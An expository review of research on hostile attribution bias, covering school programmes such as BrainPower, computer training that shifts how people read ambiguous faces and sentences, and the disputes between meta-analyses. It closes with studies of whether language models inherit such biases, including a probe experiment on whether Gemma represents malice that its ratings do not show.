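*Attributional Bias and Reactive Aggression* (Hudley and Friday, 1996) describes the design of the next trial, a harder test with 384 African-American and Latino boys at four schools and the same three kinds of group. Instructional aides led the lessons instead of graduate students.

Once again, the aggressive boys who took BrainPower gave fewer hostile explanations afterwards. Hudley and colleagues say the boys still gave fewer than the comparison groups a year later, but Frey et al. say the improvement had not lasted. This time teachers rated self-control instead of aggression, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Hudley and Friday's design also included independent observations of the boys' behaviour, but the 2007 review doesn't report them.

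After BrainPower, 43 percent of the boys had improved enough for their teachers' ratings to be closer to the average non-aggressive boy's than to the average aggressive boy's, compared with 21 percent after attention training and 18 percent with no treatment. By the one-year follow-up, 28 percent of the improved BrainPower boys had slipped back, compared with half of the improved boys in the other groups. Roughly 31 percent of all the BrainPower boys therefore had a lasting improvement, compared with about 10 percent of the boys in the other groups.

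That effect would be valuable if it is real. But the researchers turned to this count after the ordinary comparison had failed, and a cutoff can make a small shift look large if many boys are close to it. About a fifth of the boys improved without any lessons about intent, which is consistent with the fact that children chosen for being unusually aggressive tend to seem less aggressive when measured again.

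In the BrainPower group, teachers rated boys who saw less hostility as having better self-control (a correlation of −0.51 just after the lessons and −0.28 six months later). Hudley and colleagues take this as support for their theory. However, seeing hostility and self-control were largely unrelated in the comparison groups. If seeing hostility normally drives aggression, the boys in those groups who saw the most hostility should also have had the least self-control.

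Two later versions have similar problems. An after-school programme in public housing included BrainPower for 46 boys and girls, and teachers and parents reported that the children's self-control improved. But the researchers didn't assign children at random, and they counted only those who had attended at least three-quarters of the BrainPower activities. Boys also made up 68 percent of the comparison group and 37 percent of the programme group.

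A randomised trial with 66 boys tested a 32-lesson version, which kept eight BrainPower lessons on cues and accidents and added lessons on apologising and schoolwork. According to the 2007 review, 30 percent of the trained boys' remarks during an impossible puzzle were negative, compared with 54 percent of the other boys' remarks. Teachers saw more cooperation and persistence in the trained boys, but no difference in negative social behaviour. Since the comparison group received nothing, extra adult attention could explain the improvements. *A Motivational Intervention for African American Boys Labeled as Aggressive* (Graham, Taylor and Hudley, 2015) later reported on an intervention of the same length with 64 boys.

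### Programmes that teach many things at once

Most children who receive attribution retraining get it as part of a broader programme. Fast Track, an American programme lasting several years, combined social skills lessons with academic mentoring and parent training. Coping Power, which John Lochman and Karen Wells reported on in 2002, also includes attribution retraining.

Programmes of this kind reduce aggression somewhat. *Can Self-Persuasion Reduce Hostile Attribution Bias in Young Children?* (van Dijk, Thomaes and colleagues, 2018) cites a meta-analysis by Wilson and Lipsey that found an average effect of 0.26. According to the paper, nobody knows how much of this comes from attribution retraining and how much from other parts of the programmes, such as anger management.

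Researchers use mediation analysis to try to estimate how much each change in children's thinking contributed to a programme's effect. Dodge and Jennifer Godwin did this for Fast Track, which had reduced antisocial behaviour. According to *The Role of Goals, Outcome Expectations, and Normative Beliefs*, they traced the reduction to three changes: less hostile attribution, more competent ideas for solving social problems, and a lower opinion of what aggression achieves.

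As an example of such an analysis, with invented numbers, suppose that a programme lowers hostile attribution by 0.4 standard deviations and that, among children who received the same treatment, those one standard deviation lower in hostile attribution are 0.25 standard deviations lower in aggression. The estimated reduction in aggression through attribution is 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.10. If the programme lowers aggression by 0.25 in total, changed attributions are credited with 40 percent of the reduction.

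The first number is trustworthy because the researchers assigned the programme at random. The second is only a correlation, since they did not randomise the children's attributions. Parents who learned to stay calm may have made their children both less suspicious and less aggressive. A boy who fights less may also meet less hostility from classmates and become less suspicious as a result. If the true effect of attribution on aggression were 0.10 instead of 0.25, the share would fall from 40 to 16 percent, and the trial's data would not reveal the error.

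Later work on Fast Track has the same limitation and uses even broader categories. *Fast Track Intervention Effects and Mechanisms of Action Through Established Adulthood* examines outcomes at age 31 and which childhood skills might explain them. Its interpersonal skills category covers both getting on with other children and not alienating them through aggression, so it can't isolate how children read intent.

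### A message to other schools

Changing only attributions would avoid these problems. Van Dijk and Thomaes's team came close to this in two experiments with Dutch children aged four to nine who had given many hostile answers to ambiguous stories. An experimenter asked some of them to record a video for other schools, explaining why the child in a story might not have meant to cause harm. For example, they might explain why a child knocked over a tower by accident. The researchers call this self-persuasion, because people who argue publicly for a view tend to move towards it. Children in the control group only described the stories. In the second experiment, a third group watched the experimenter make the argument.

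Each child then went to another room and responded to new stories for an assistant who didn't know what the child had done. Afterwards, the child opened a box that should have contained a toy they had picked out as a present. It was empty, and the assistant said that the last child had probably taken the toy. Each child chose ten stickers for the supposed thief from a box that included some torn ones, and said why they thought the toy was gone.

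| | Exp. 1: own message | Exp. 1: control | Exp. 2: own message | Exp. 2: adult's message | Exp. 2: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile answers to stories, before | 58% | 58% | 60% | 62% | 58% |
| Hostile answers to stories, after | 28% | 49% | 25% | 26% | 52% |
| Hostile answers about the missing toy | 20% | 22% | 33% | 29% | 47% |
| Torn stickers given | 17% | 32% | 27% | 27% | 32% |

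A message lasting a few minutes halved children's hostile answers to stories, whoever delivered it, but made no reliable difference to what they thought about their own missing toy. In the first experiment, boys who had recorded the message gave the thief about half as many torn stickers as other boys, but the second experiment didn't reproduce this. Teachers' ratings of the children's aggression a week after the first experiment had fallen by the same small amount in both groups.

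These experiments can't rule out a modest effect on behaviour. In the second, the results for the toy and the stickers leaned in the right direction. In the first, the control children rarely blamed the supposed thief anyway, so there was little room for improvement. Still, this is the most direct evidence here on what happens when attribution changes without lessons about responses, and it gives little reason to expect children who answer stories more charitably to behave better when something happens to them. (Computer-based training, which also concentrates on interpretation, is another way to test this.)

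### Practising while angry, and practising online

The children with empty boxes may have known the lesson and been too upset to use it. If so, they should practise while upset. In virtual reality, a therapist can ruin a boy's game and have him look for other explanations right away. In the earlier experiment with Dutch boys, a ruined virtual game made them angry, by their own ratings. The experimenters only measured the boys' interpretations and didn't try to change them, so the results are a reason to try the method but can't show that it makes anyone less aggressive.

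Online programmes are cheaper but much less realistic. In *The impact of online situational interventions on hostile attribution bias*, Ye, Wang and Xu (2025) tested one that they present as a way to prevent adolescent crime. The 26 participants in the hostile attribution part were university students from a pool aged 18 to 23, and all had scored in the top 30 percent for the bias. Half read two stories, answered questions about them and saw the correct answers with explanations. The other half watched an unrelated documentary. Everyone then filled in the hostile attribution questionnaire again.

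Average scores fell from 68.5 to 55.2 after the stories and from 63.6 to 62.2 after the documentary. Comparing the two changes gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the stories may have had an effect. But the story group started almost five points higher, and very high scores tend to fall when people repeat a test. The students had also just seen which answers the researchers considered correct.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the programme "effectively decreased aggressive behavior", but they didn't measure aggression after it. They base their conclusion partly on a survey of 559 other students, in which hostile attribution correlated at 0.58 with aggression. That is far above the correlation of about 0.16 in the large meta-analysis of children, probably in part because the students filled in both questionnaires about themselves and the aggression questionnaire includes a section on hostility.

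### What the more successful programmes have in common

In trials where teachers or observers noticed better behaviour, the children had usually met in groups for weeks, acted out everyday incidents, and learned what to do as well as what to think. Newer treatments share some of these components. *Group CBT targeting hostile attribution bias in adolescents and young adults* describes a therapy that teaches young people with autistic traits to separate facts from assumptions, judge how confident they are, and calm themselves. None of these trials removed one component to see whether the rest still worked. An obvious experiment would be to give some boys only BrainPower's eight lessons on cues and accidents and others the full twelve.

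Changing a different belief can also reduce aggression. In *An Implicit Theories of Personality Intervention Reduces Adolescent Aggression*, Yeager, Trzesniewski and Dweck (2012) studied 230 students aged 14 to 16 and taught some of them, over six sessions, that people can change. A month later, those students behaved less aggressively than students who had learned coping skills or received no intervention. A boy who believes people can change can accept that somebody meant to hurt him and still see less point in revenge.

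### When another child does mean harm

Van Dijk and Thomaes's team acknowledge that some children may be suspicious because other people have harmed them. Hudley and colleagues say they don't want to teach children that all behaviour is benign, and BrainPower includes lessons on recognising hostile cues. But the boys also learn to assume an accident when the cues are unclear, which is better advice in some schools than in others.

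In the corridor example, which uses invented likelihoods, a hard knock is five times as likely if the other child is hostile. A boy who assumes the knock was an accident will be right 64 percent of the time if one child in ten is hostile, but only 17 percent of the time if half are.

The main results of these trials can't show whether the lessons left any boys too trusting. They measure how often boys interpret ambiguous acts as hostile, so a boy who has become better at reading cues and a boy who has just stopped saying "on purpose" both look like successes. Adding some clearly hostile acts to the tests would distinguish the two boys.

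The lessons about how to respond are safer in this respect, because they don't require a child to misjudge anyone's intentions. A boy in a violent school can go on believing that most knocks are deliberate and still learn to walk away or fetch a teacher. This avoids a fight when the knock was deliberate, and he loses very little by doing it when the knock was an accident.

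## Computer training of benign interpretations

Cognitive bias modification of interpretation (CBM-I) uses repeated computer exercises that reward benign readings of ambiguous faces or situations. Programmes like BrainPower also teach children how to behave, but CBM-I does not, so it is a more direct test of whether hostile readings cause aggression.

### Where happy turns into angry

The best-known version uses faces. Ian Penton-Voak, Marcus Munafò and four colleagues introduced it in 2013 in *Increasing Recognition of Happiness in Ambiguous Facial Expressions Reduces Anger*. Kuin, Masthoff and colleagues later tried it in a Dutch prison and describe the procedure in detail in *Changing perception*.

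A computer merges photographs of 20 smiling men into one happy face, merges angry photographs of the same men into one angry face, and generates a sequence of 15 images from happy to angry. The images in the middle look a little like both. One image at a time appears for 150 milliseconds, and the participant presses one key for happy or another for angry, with no option for "not sure". After 45 trials, the computer calculates the participant's balance point, the place in the sequence where his answers switch from "happy" to "angry".

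Suppose a boy calls images 1 to 7 happy and the rest angry. During training, the computer treats images 8 and 9 as happy too. If he answers "angry" to image 8, a red cross appears with a message that he is wrong and the face was happy. People in the control group also get feedback, but it follows their own balance point and so mostly confirms the answers they already give. In the prison version, the men did five daily sessions in a week, each with 186 training trials.

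Nothing about image 8 makes "happy" the right answer. In signal detection terms, the training shifts people's response bias and isn't meant to make them better at telling happy faces from angry ones. Someone whose balance point was already sensible could end up too charitable.

### The 2013 experiments

Penton-Voak and Munafò's team first tested 40 healthy adults. Those who received the shifted feedback began to see more of the ambiguous faces as happy and afterwards reported feeling less angry than the control group.

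The second, more important experiment involved 46 adolescents aged 11 to 16 whom courts or schools had referred to a youth programme because they were at high risk of offending. About 70 percent already had a criminal record, according to Time's *Study Shows Seeing Smiles Can Lower Aggression*. The programme's staff recorded aggressive incidents for a week before the training and two weeks after it, without knowing which adolescents had received the shifted feedback. Both the staff's records and the adolescents' own reports showed less aggression in the trained group. Munafò put the gap between the groups at 30 percent in Texas Public Radio's *Would Angry Teens Chill Out If They Saw More Happy Faces?* (2013).

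The third experiment in the University of Bristol's *Seeing happiness in ambiguous facial expressions reduces aggressive behaviour* (2013) used no feedback. Looking at one kind of image for a long time makes later images seem less like it, so the researchers showed some of 53 healthy adults only angry faces and the others an equal mix of happy and angry ones. The first group then saw more happiness in ambiguous faces and reported less anger and aggression. Most people would expect a long series of angry faces to worsen their mood, so it is less likely that participants were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

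The researchers concluded that they had strong evidence that emotion processing plays a causal role in anger and aggression. Random assignment and staff who didn't know which group participants were in support a causal claim. But only one of the three experiments measured behaviour, and with about 23 adolescents in each group, it could reliably detect only a large effect. Positive results from trials that small often overstate the true effect.

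### Aggressive boys and violent prisoners

Hiemstra, Orobio De Castro and Thomaes (2018), in *Reducing Aggressive Children's Hostile Attributions*, tried the same method on Dutch boys at special schools for children with severe behaviour problems. They made the faces from photographs of nine boys from an acting class. In their first experiment, 59 boys aged 9 to 14 did the exercises on five consecutive school days. The share of images that the trained boys called angry fell from 50 percent to 29 percent, while the control boys, who got no feedback, stayed at about half. Teachers, who didn't know which boys had been trained, reported that aggression fell by the same amount in both groups.

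The second experiment, with 75 boys and only three days of training, produced a smaller shift in how the boys judged the faces (from 49 to 41 percent) but included a better test of how they treated other people. Each boy created a profile page, and other boys, who were fictitious, left comments such as "Wow..!" and "..Sick!" that could be admiring or rude. The boy could reply to each commenter and increase or reduce the money that commenter would receive.

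The trained boys took away no less money than the control boys. More of them posted a nasty reply (30 percent against 16), though chance could explain the difference. The two groups also didn't reliably differ in how much they thought the commenters wanted to be mean, with averages of 1.30 and 1.55 out of 4. So the training changed how the boys labelled photographs without clearly changing how they read an ambiguous comment a few minutes later.

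Hiemstra and colleagues say that the boys in the first experiment moved from a hostile bias to an unbiased interpretation. That is doubtful, since a boy who calls half of the sequence angry doesn't look especially hostile, and the researchers tested no non-aggressive boys for comparison. The training may have had little bias to correct. Each experiment was also too small to have a good chance of detecting an effect on aggression below about d = 0.7.

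Kuin and colleagues found the same split in 90 male prisoners, nearly all of whom had committed a violent crime. After a week of training that involved pressing two keys, the trained men's balance point was 3.7 images further towards the angry end than the control group's. Six weeks later, it was still 2.6 images further. But neither the men's weekly reports nor the staff's observations showed a clear change in aggression, and the men were no more helpful or friendly.

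Prison may have been a poor place to look for a benefit, because close supervision leaves little aggression to reduce. The trial could also have missed a small one, and the men's own reports of aggression leaned slightly in the right direction. Kuin and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that seeing anger in faces doesn't cause aggression. Their earlier study with the same task found no significant link between the two, but newer evidence supports one. In *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy*, Stein, Gehrer and colleagues (2024) tested 65 imprisoned violent offenders. The offenders were more likely than a comparison group to call an evenly blended face angry, especially if they scored high on aggression, according to PsyPost's *Violent offenders more likely to perceive ambiguous faces as angry*. This link doesn't show that training people to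 see less anger in faces would make them less aggressive.

### Sentences instead of faces

Other versions of CBM-I train people on situations, which are closer to the ambiguous provocations that psychologists use to measure hostile attribution. *Interpretation Bias Modification for Hostility* (van Teffelen, Lobbestael and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that combined two such exercises.

In one exercise, participants saw a word such as "rude" or "unaware", followed by a sentence about someone talking loudly while the participant was trying to concentrate. They said whether the word and the sentence were related, and the computer marked them correct when they accepted the neutral word or rejected the hostile one. In the other exercise, they read that somebody nearby was laughing very loudly, then filled in the missing letter in a statement that this person was "unaw_re" of the noise. They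 then answered whether the person was trying to annoy others, and the correct answer was "no". The control group did similar exercises about neutral matters, such as a friend who sees a squirrel in the park.

The 135 participants all scored high on a hostility questionnaire. Some came from psychiatric clinics, but most had answered an advertisement for "people with a short fuse". They did eight sessions at home over about four weeks, and neither they nor the experimenters knew who was in which group. These are the average scores before and after:

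| Measure | Benign training | Control exercises |
|---|---|---|
| How well hostile words fit ambiguous sentences (1 to 6) | 3.4 → 2.4 | 3.4 → 3.2 |
| Hostile explanations for short stories (0 to 48) | 15.9 → 11.4 | 15.5 → 14.7 |
| Anger over the past three days (15 to 60) | 29.3 → 24.3 | 28.0 → 23.6 |
| Aggression over the past three days (11 to 55) | 15.9 → 14.2 | 14.8 → 14.2 |
| Pins stuck in a voodoo doll (0 to 51) | 10.2 → 7.0 | 11.1 → 11.2 |

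The biggest change was on the word test, which was most like the training. The difference between the groups after training, divided by the standard deviation, gives a d of nearly 0.8 for the word test and about 0.4 for the stories, where the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). The paper reports 0.33 for the word test, which seems to come from a different calculation. People in both groups reported much less anger, so without a control group the training would have appeared to reduce it.

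The voodoo doll task was the exception. Participants imagined that somebody had cut in front of them at a supermarket checkout and made them drop their shopping. They could then stick pins into an on-screen doll that represented that person. The trained group used fewer pins, and van Teffelen and colleagues count this as some evidence that the training reduces aggression.

They also acknowledge that it may be a false positive, and their analysis gives another reason to think so. They used Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of a count is about equal to its average. In the control group, the final average was 11 pins, but the variance was about 178, or 16 times as large. Unless people's starting scores explain nearly all of that spread, the method will make a chance difference look reliable. When they registered the trial, they had planned a different analysis, but they switched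 because the scores were so skewed. Even if the result is real, sticking pins in a picture after reading about a rude shopper is still rather similar to the training.

### Two reviews with opposite verdicts

In *A systematic review with meta-analysis of cognitive bias modification interventions*, Ciesinski, Himelein-Wachowiak and colleagues (2023) pooled 29 trials with 2,334 people and judged the method effective for treating aggressive behaviour. In *The effects of cognitive bias modification on hostile interpretation bias*, Nouran AlMoghrabi and four colleagues pooled 16 randomised studies with 1,449 people but found too little evidence to recommend it.

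In the second review, training on average reduced hostile interpretation (d = −0.62), increased benign interpretation (0.71) and slightly reduced aggression (−0.28). But the effects on interpretation were significant only when the test resembled the training, and the effect on aggression was significant only when people rated their own aggression. On other measures of aggression, such as staff or teacher reports, the effect was small, and it fell to zero when one study with an exceptionally large result was excluded.

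Self-reports are weak evidence that a treatment like this works. After a computer has told participants hundreds of times that the hostile answer is wrong, they can easily guess what the researchers hope to see on the next questionnaire. Using an untreated comparison group makes the problem worse, because only the trained participants have been shown which answers are wanted. *Modification of hostile attribution bias*, a 2020 trial with adolescents, found a drop in self-reported reactive aggression but not in proactive aggression, as Crick and Dodge's model would predict. The paper calls for an active control group and more kinds of measures.

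*One research question, two meta-analyses, three conclusions* (2024), a commentary by van Dijk, AlMoghrabi and Leijten, tries to explain the disagreement. It isn't neutral, because van Dijk and AlMoghrabi also worked on the sceptical review. The three researchers argue that the reviews addressed different questions under similar names, because their definitions of both the treatment and the outcomes differed. Ciesinski and colleagues reviewed cognitive bias modification for anger and aggression, which also includes training people to direct their attention away from threats. AlMoghrabi's team reviewed only interpretation training.

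The commentary also says that the conclusion can depend on how researchers measured the outcome, and that reviewers should not rely on statistical significance when they have too few studies to compare types of measure. In an invented example, the average effect is −0.35 on self-reports (standard error 0.12) and −0.10 on observers' reports (standard error 0.15). The difference of 0.25 isn't significant, because its standard error is about 0.19. A reviewer might conclude that the type of measure doesn't matter and report one overall benefit, even though the observers' reports show little evidence of it.

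The same caution applies to the sceptical review. In the example, the self-report effect is significant and the observers' effect isn't, but that doesn't prove the two effects differ. The stronger argument is that the estimate itself falls to zero when one study is left out. Dropping a study after seeing its result can be arbitrary, but whether a treatment looks effective shouldn't depend on one trial.

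The commentary tries to reconcile the two reviews by concluding that CBM-I works as an experimental way to change interpretations, but not as a standalone treatment for aggression. The claim about treatment is well supported, but the claim about interpretations is slightly too strong, because the effects were reliable only on tests that resembled the exercises.

### Newer trials

The latest results don't remove the doubts about the treatment. Zeng and four colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 121 Chinese middle-school students to eight sessions of word-and-sentence training or a placebo task. Their paper appeared online in March 2023, just after the sceptical review's search ended. The trained students reported a larger drop in reactive aggression online, such as attacking somebody who posts an unflattering picture of them. But their hostile attribution didn't fall reliably more than the placebo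 group's, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to less suspicious interpretations. The expected pattern, in which training lowers suspicion and thereby reduces aggression, appeared only among the girls.

*A Pilot Randomized Controlled Trial of Cognitive Bias Modification* (2025), a Temple University thesis, tested this training on people with intermittent explosive disorder, a condition marked by repeated aggressive outbursts. Twenty-two people did eight sessions of attention and interpretation exercises that rewarded non-hostile responses. Another 22 did a placebo version that rewarded hostile and non-hostile responses equally. Compared with the placebo, the training reduced interpretation bias but not aggression.

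The thesis also reports that only the trained group improved significantly in anger, hostile attribution and satisfaction with life, but this doesn't show that the two groups' improvements differed. With 22 people in each group, the trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile effect on aggression.

### What people learn from being told they are wrong

Someone who has done hundreds of trials may have learned to see other people as friendlier, or just to press "happy" more often when a blurry face flashes up. Researchers have to test people on a different task to find out which.

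The boys in Hiemstra's study practised on faces, and their judgements of other boys' comments didn't reliably change. In *CBM-I Training and Its Effect on Interpretations of Intent*, AlMoghrabi, Franken and colleagues (2021) trained 40 students to judge people's intentions more positively and 40 to judge them as more hostile, and compared them with 40 controls. The students' judgements of intent shifted, but the training didn't carry over to how they interpreted faces, or to their attention, mood or aggression. Kuin and colleagues cite experiments in which training on one set of faces did carry over to new faces, but judging a new face in the same task is much closer to the training than judging a classmate's remark.

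Training can therefore change someone's answers on the trained task without changing how that person interprets others' behavior. The Dutch children who recorded a video about accidents showed a similar gap when they found their toy missing.

The feedback was supposed to teach the boys that ambiguous faces are less hostile than they look. Hiemstra and colleagues suggest that a suspicious boy who is repeatedly told that an angry-looking face is happy could instead conclude that people who are angry with him don't always show it.

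## Whether language models take over human biases

The boys in Hiemstra's study learned to call ambiguous faces happy because a computer kept marking "happy" as the right answer. Developers also train language models with feedback, on a much larger scale. It is similarly unclear whether a model that gives charitable answers infers little malice in people or has only learned that those answers score well.

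### How a human habit could reach a model

Most of what a language model learns about people comes from its pretraining text. That text may exaggerate how often people mean harm, because people write about some events far more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 1,000 times one person bumps into another in a corridor, 20 are deliberate. If people write about half of the deliberate bumps and one in a hundred of the accidents, the text will contain about ten of each. A model that took its prior from this text would put the probability that a bump was deliberate at about 50 percent, when the true figure is 2 percent.

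Text can also understate hostility, because people often hide spiteful motives or give respectable reasons instead. Liu, Geng and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025) that editing removes mistakes and bad reasoning from books, news articles and blog posts, which may give models a false impression of how people behave. Writers also tend to explain a character's motive when it matters to the story. A model might therefore learn to infer spite when a text mentions a grudge, and rarely otherwise.

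A more direct route is to train a model on records of people's choices. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues made Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each experiment in words and trained the model to predict only the participants' responses. In tests on new participants, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person made, compared with 56 percent for Llama without this training.

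Centaur also learned a human weakness. In economic games, it predicted human players' moves with 64 percent accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35 percent, and people in the original study had shown the same pattern. Most of Centaur's training data concerns gambles, memory and learning, so its behavior is weak evidence about hostile attribution. But a model trained the same way on aggressive boys' explanations of spilled milk would presumably learn to attribute the spill to hostile intent.

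Raters' preferences can pass a bias on to a model during post-training. Suppose a user asks why a friend hasn't replied to a message. A rater may prefer "she's probably busy" to "she's punishing you" because it is kinder, whether or not it is true. Thousands of such choices could teach a model to sound charitable. Raters who prefer a refusal whenever a request looks dangerous would instead make the model treat users with more suspicion.

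### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to find out whether pretraining or fine-tuning matters more to a model's biases. They started with two base models (models that have had only pretraining), OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Developers had already made fine-tuned versions of both using instruction data, which consists of example requests with good answers. They trained OLMo on Tulu-2, which contains dialogues, and T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on each dataset three times, using different random seeds because chance affects training. This produced 12 models.

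Each model was scored on 32 cognitive biases by comparing its answers to neutral and loaded prompts. For anchoring, the neutral prompt asked what percentage to allocate to some purpose, and the loaded prompt first asked whether the allocation should be more than 74 percent. A model that gave higher figures after the loaded prompt got a positive score of up to 1.

The models' sets of 32 scores were more alike when the models shared a base than when they shared instruction data such as Tulu-2, which suggests that the biases did not come mainly from the instruction data. On average, models with different bases were 12 percent further apart than models with the same base. The gap was 4 percent when the researchers grouped the models by instruction data, and 1 percent when they grouped them at random. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B also grouped mainly by base model.

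Pretraining therefore seems to matter more, but a 12 percent gap is modest. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so the experiment can't show that the pretraining text was responsible. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the swap didn't include training on raters' preferences. The 32 biases included stereotyping and favouring one's own group, but not hostile attribution.

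Itzhak and colleagues describe the biases as planted in pretraining, but the base models barely showed some of them. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. After their original fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most of the models still showed bias in the direction associated with their base model. Pretraining may therefore give a model a disposition that becomes visible only after further training.

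### Harm that nobody wanted

A bias closer to hostile attribution also appears after fine-tuning. People are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful, even if the person who caused it didn't care either way. Psychologists call this the Knobe effect. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested it with 80 short scenarios. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for harmful side effects than for helpful ones:

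| Model | Base version | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, 22 people rated 20 of the same scenarios, and the difference was 3.15. The difference for the larger Gemma model was nearly twice that.

The bias appears during fine-tuning, and Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the models learn it then. But the swap experiment suggests that a bias appearing at one stage can depend mostly on an earlier one. Raimondi and colleagues themselves suggest that fine-tuning may amplify something already latent in the base model.

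Copying the base model's internal activity into a single layer of the fine-tuned model almost entirely removed the difference. But this may just make a model behave more like its base in general. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 56 to 46 percent, close to the base model's 43 percent.

Respondents can also call the deaths intentional without thinking that Bill wanted them, since in the scenario he didn't care. A test of hostile attribution has to include a question about his motive.

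### Why did the doctor report his colleague?

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) examines how five models attribute motives, and *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) extends the work to newer models. Both studies use a story in which the reader is a doctor whose colleague, Dr Schmitt, bills an insurer for treatments he never provided. Another colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

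Readers rate 12 statements about Dr Bauer's motives from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three of them concern malice: that he wanted to harm others, humiliate them or make them look bad. The human ratings came from 867 people in two earlier samples. This table shows how far the models' average ratings were above or below people's when Dr Bauer reported the fraud:

| Models | Concern for others | Self-interest | Wish to harm |
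|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | +0.87 to +1.16 | −0.87 to −1.24 | −0.47 to −0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 | +0.59 to +1.59 | −0.10 to −1.46 | −0.08 to −1.71 |
| Five models in Wu and Dreher's study | +0.59 to +2.40 | −0.56 to −1.89 | −0.69 to −2.35 |

Gemma's range for a wish to harm also covers the version in which Dr Bauer kept quiet. All ten models attributed less malice to him than people did, although one Claude rating was only 0.08 points lower.

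Wu and Dreher also found that people who thought Dr Bauer wanted to do harm judged his character more harshly, and that this link was reliably weaker in four of the five models they tested. However, the models' ratings tended to bunch at one end of the scale, which can distort such comparisons.

A statement about wanting to harm others puts the idea of malice into the reader's head. To see whether it would come up without a prompt, Wu and Shi used a similar story about an insurance employee called Stephan, whose colleagues had given customers misleading advice. In an earlier study, 201 people had explained his behaviour in their own words. Gemma 4 12B completed a sentence about what he wanted 100 times for each version of the story. The researchers also tried adding a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, or an irrelevant one about moving his armchair. These are the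 percentages of answers that mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues:

| | Kept quiet | Reported internally | Told the regulator | Told a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.5% | 11.8% | 9.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemma, original story | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Gemma, with the armchair | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma, with a grudge | 69% | 61% | 55% | 93% |

Gemma can attribute malice, but it almost never did so until the story supplied a reason. Some of its completions mentioned fewer motives overall than people's answers did, which could explain part of the gap but not all of it. When Stephan reported the problem internally, people and Gemma both mentioned about 1.7 of the study's four kinds of motive per answer, but Gemma never mentioned malice.

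However, about nine in ten people didn't mention malice either. The human figures may come from a suspicious minority, and 100 completions from one model are more like 100 answers from one person than one answer each from 100 people, so comparing the percentages may overstate how much Gemma differs from a typical person. It's also hard to say whether 93 percent is a sensible response to a grudge, because no people were tested on that version.

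### Is the malice missing or hidden?

Gemma might rate malice low because it infers little malice, or it might infer malice but not report it, perhaps because post-training has discouraged unkind remarks about people who expose fraud. Wu and Shi investigated this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in a model's internal activity.

The researchers described 70 everyday events and wrote four endings for each. In one, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs has a dog, which the lease forbids. Depending on the ending, Tom believes in following rules, is worried about the dog, wants the tenant's larger flat, or wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument. For each text, the researchers recorded Gemma's internal activity when it was about to rate the character's motive.

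This activity is a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the total is high for spiteful endings and low for the others. Since every event appears with all four endings, the probe can't succeed just by detecting which event occurred.

Wu and Shi then applied the probe to the story about Dr Bauer and converted the result to a simple scale:

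internal reading = (Dr Bauer's score − average score for dutiful endings) ÷ (average score for spiteful endings − average score for dutiful endings)

An internal reading of 1 means Gemma's activity resembles its activity when a text openly states spite, and 0 means it resembles its activity when a text states duty. Gemma's ratings are put on the same kind of scale. If Gemma were inferring malice without reporting it, the internal reading should be well above the rating.

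The internal reading and the rating were close. When Dr Bauer told the compliance department, the internal reading was 0.10 and the rating was −0.02. They were 0.16 and 0.01 when he told the authorities, and 0.53 and 0.46 when he went to the newspaper. The probe could detect malice in this story, because the internal reading rose to at least 0.90 when the researchers added that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt. Gemma therefore seems to have represented little malice beyond what its ratings showed.

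A small amount of suppression remains possible. All three differences are in that direction, and two are at the edge of their 95 percent intervals (one is −0.12, in an interval from −0.12 to 0.06), which suggests that the method for calculating the intervals shifted the results. When the story openly stated a wish to harm, some of Gemma's ratings were as low as 0.52, well below the internal reading. The probe also detects only what a weighted sum can capture, so Gemma might represent malice in some other way.

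Wu and Shi also changed Gemma's activity directly, by adding 88 percent of the average difference between its activity for spiteful and dutiful endings. This brought the ratings of malice up to the human level, which is evidence that Gemma's answers depend on this kind of activity. But it also raised the ratings of self-interest, so the effect wasn't specific to malice.

The results for virtue were different. When Dr Bauer told the compliance department, Gemma's rating of his concern for others was 0.79 on this scale, but the internal reading was 0.05. This gap might arise if post-training had rewarded kind answers, though the study can't show that it did.

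The base version of Gemma's ratings varied too little to help settle which stage of training was responsible. It rated texts that stated a motive only about half a point higher than texts that stated the opposite, compared with 2.3 to 2.7 points for the fine-tuned version. Raimondi's results may have the same problem, because a base model that gives every scenario a similar rating will show almost no Knobe effect, whatever it has learned about intent.

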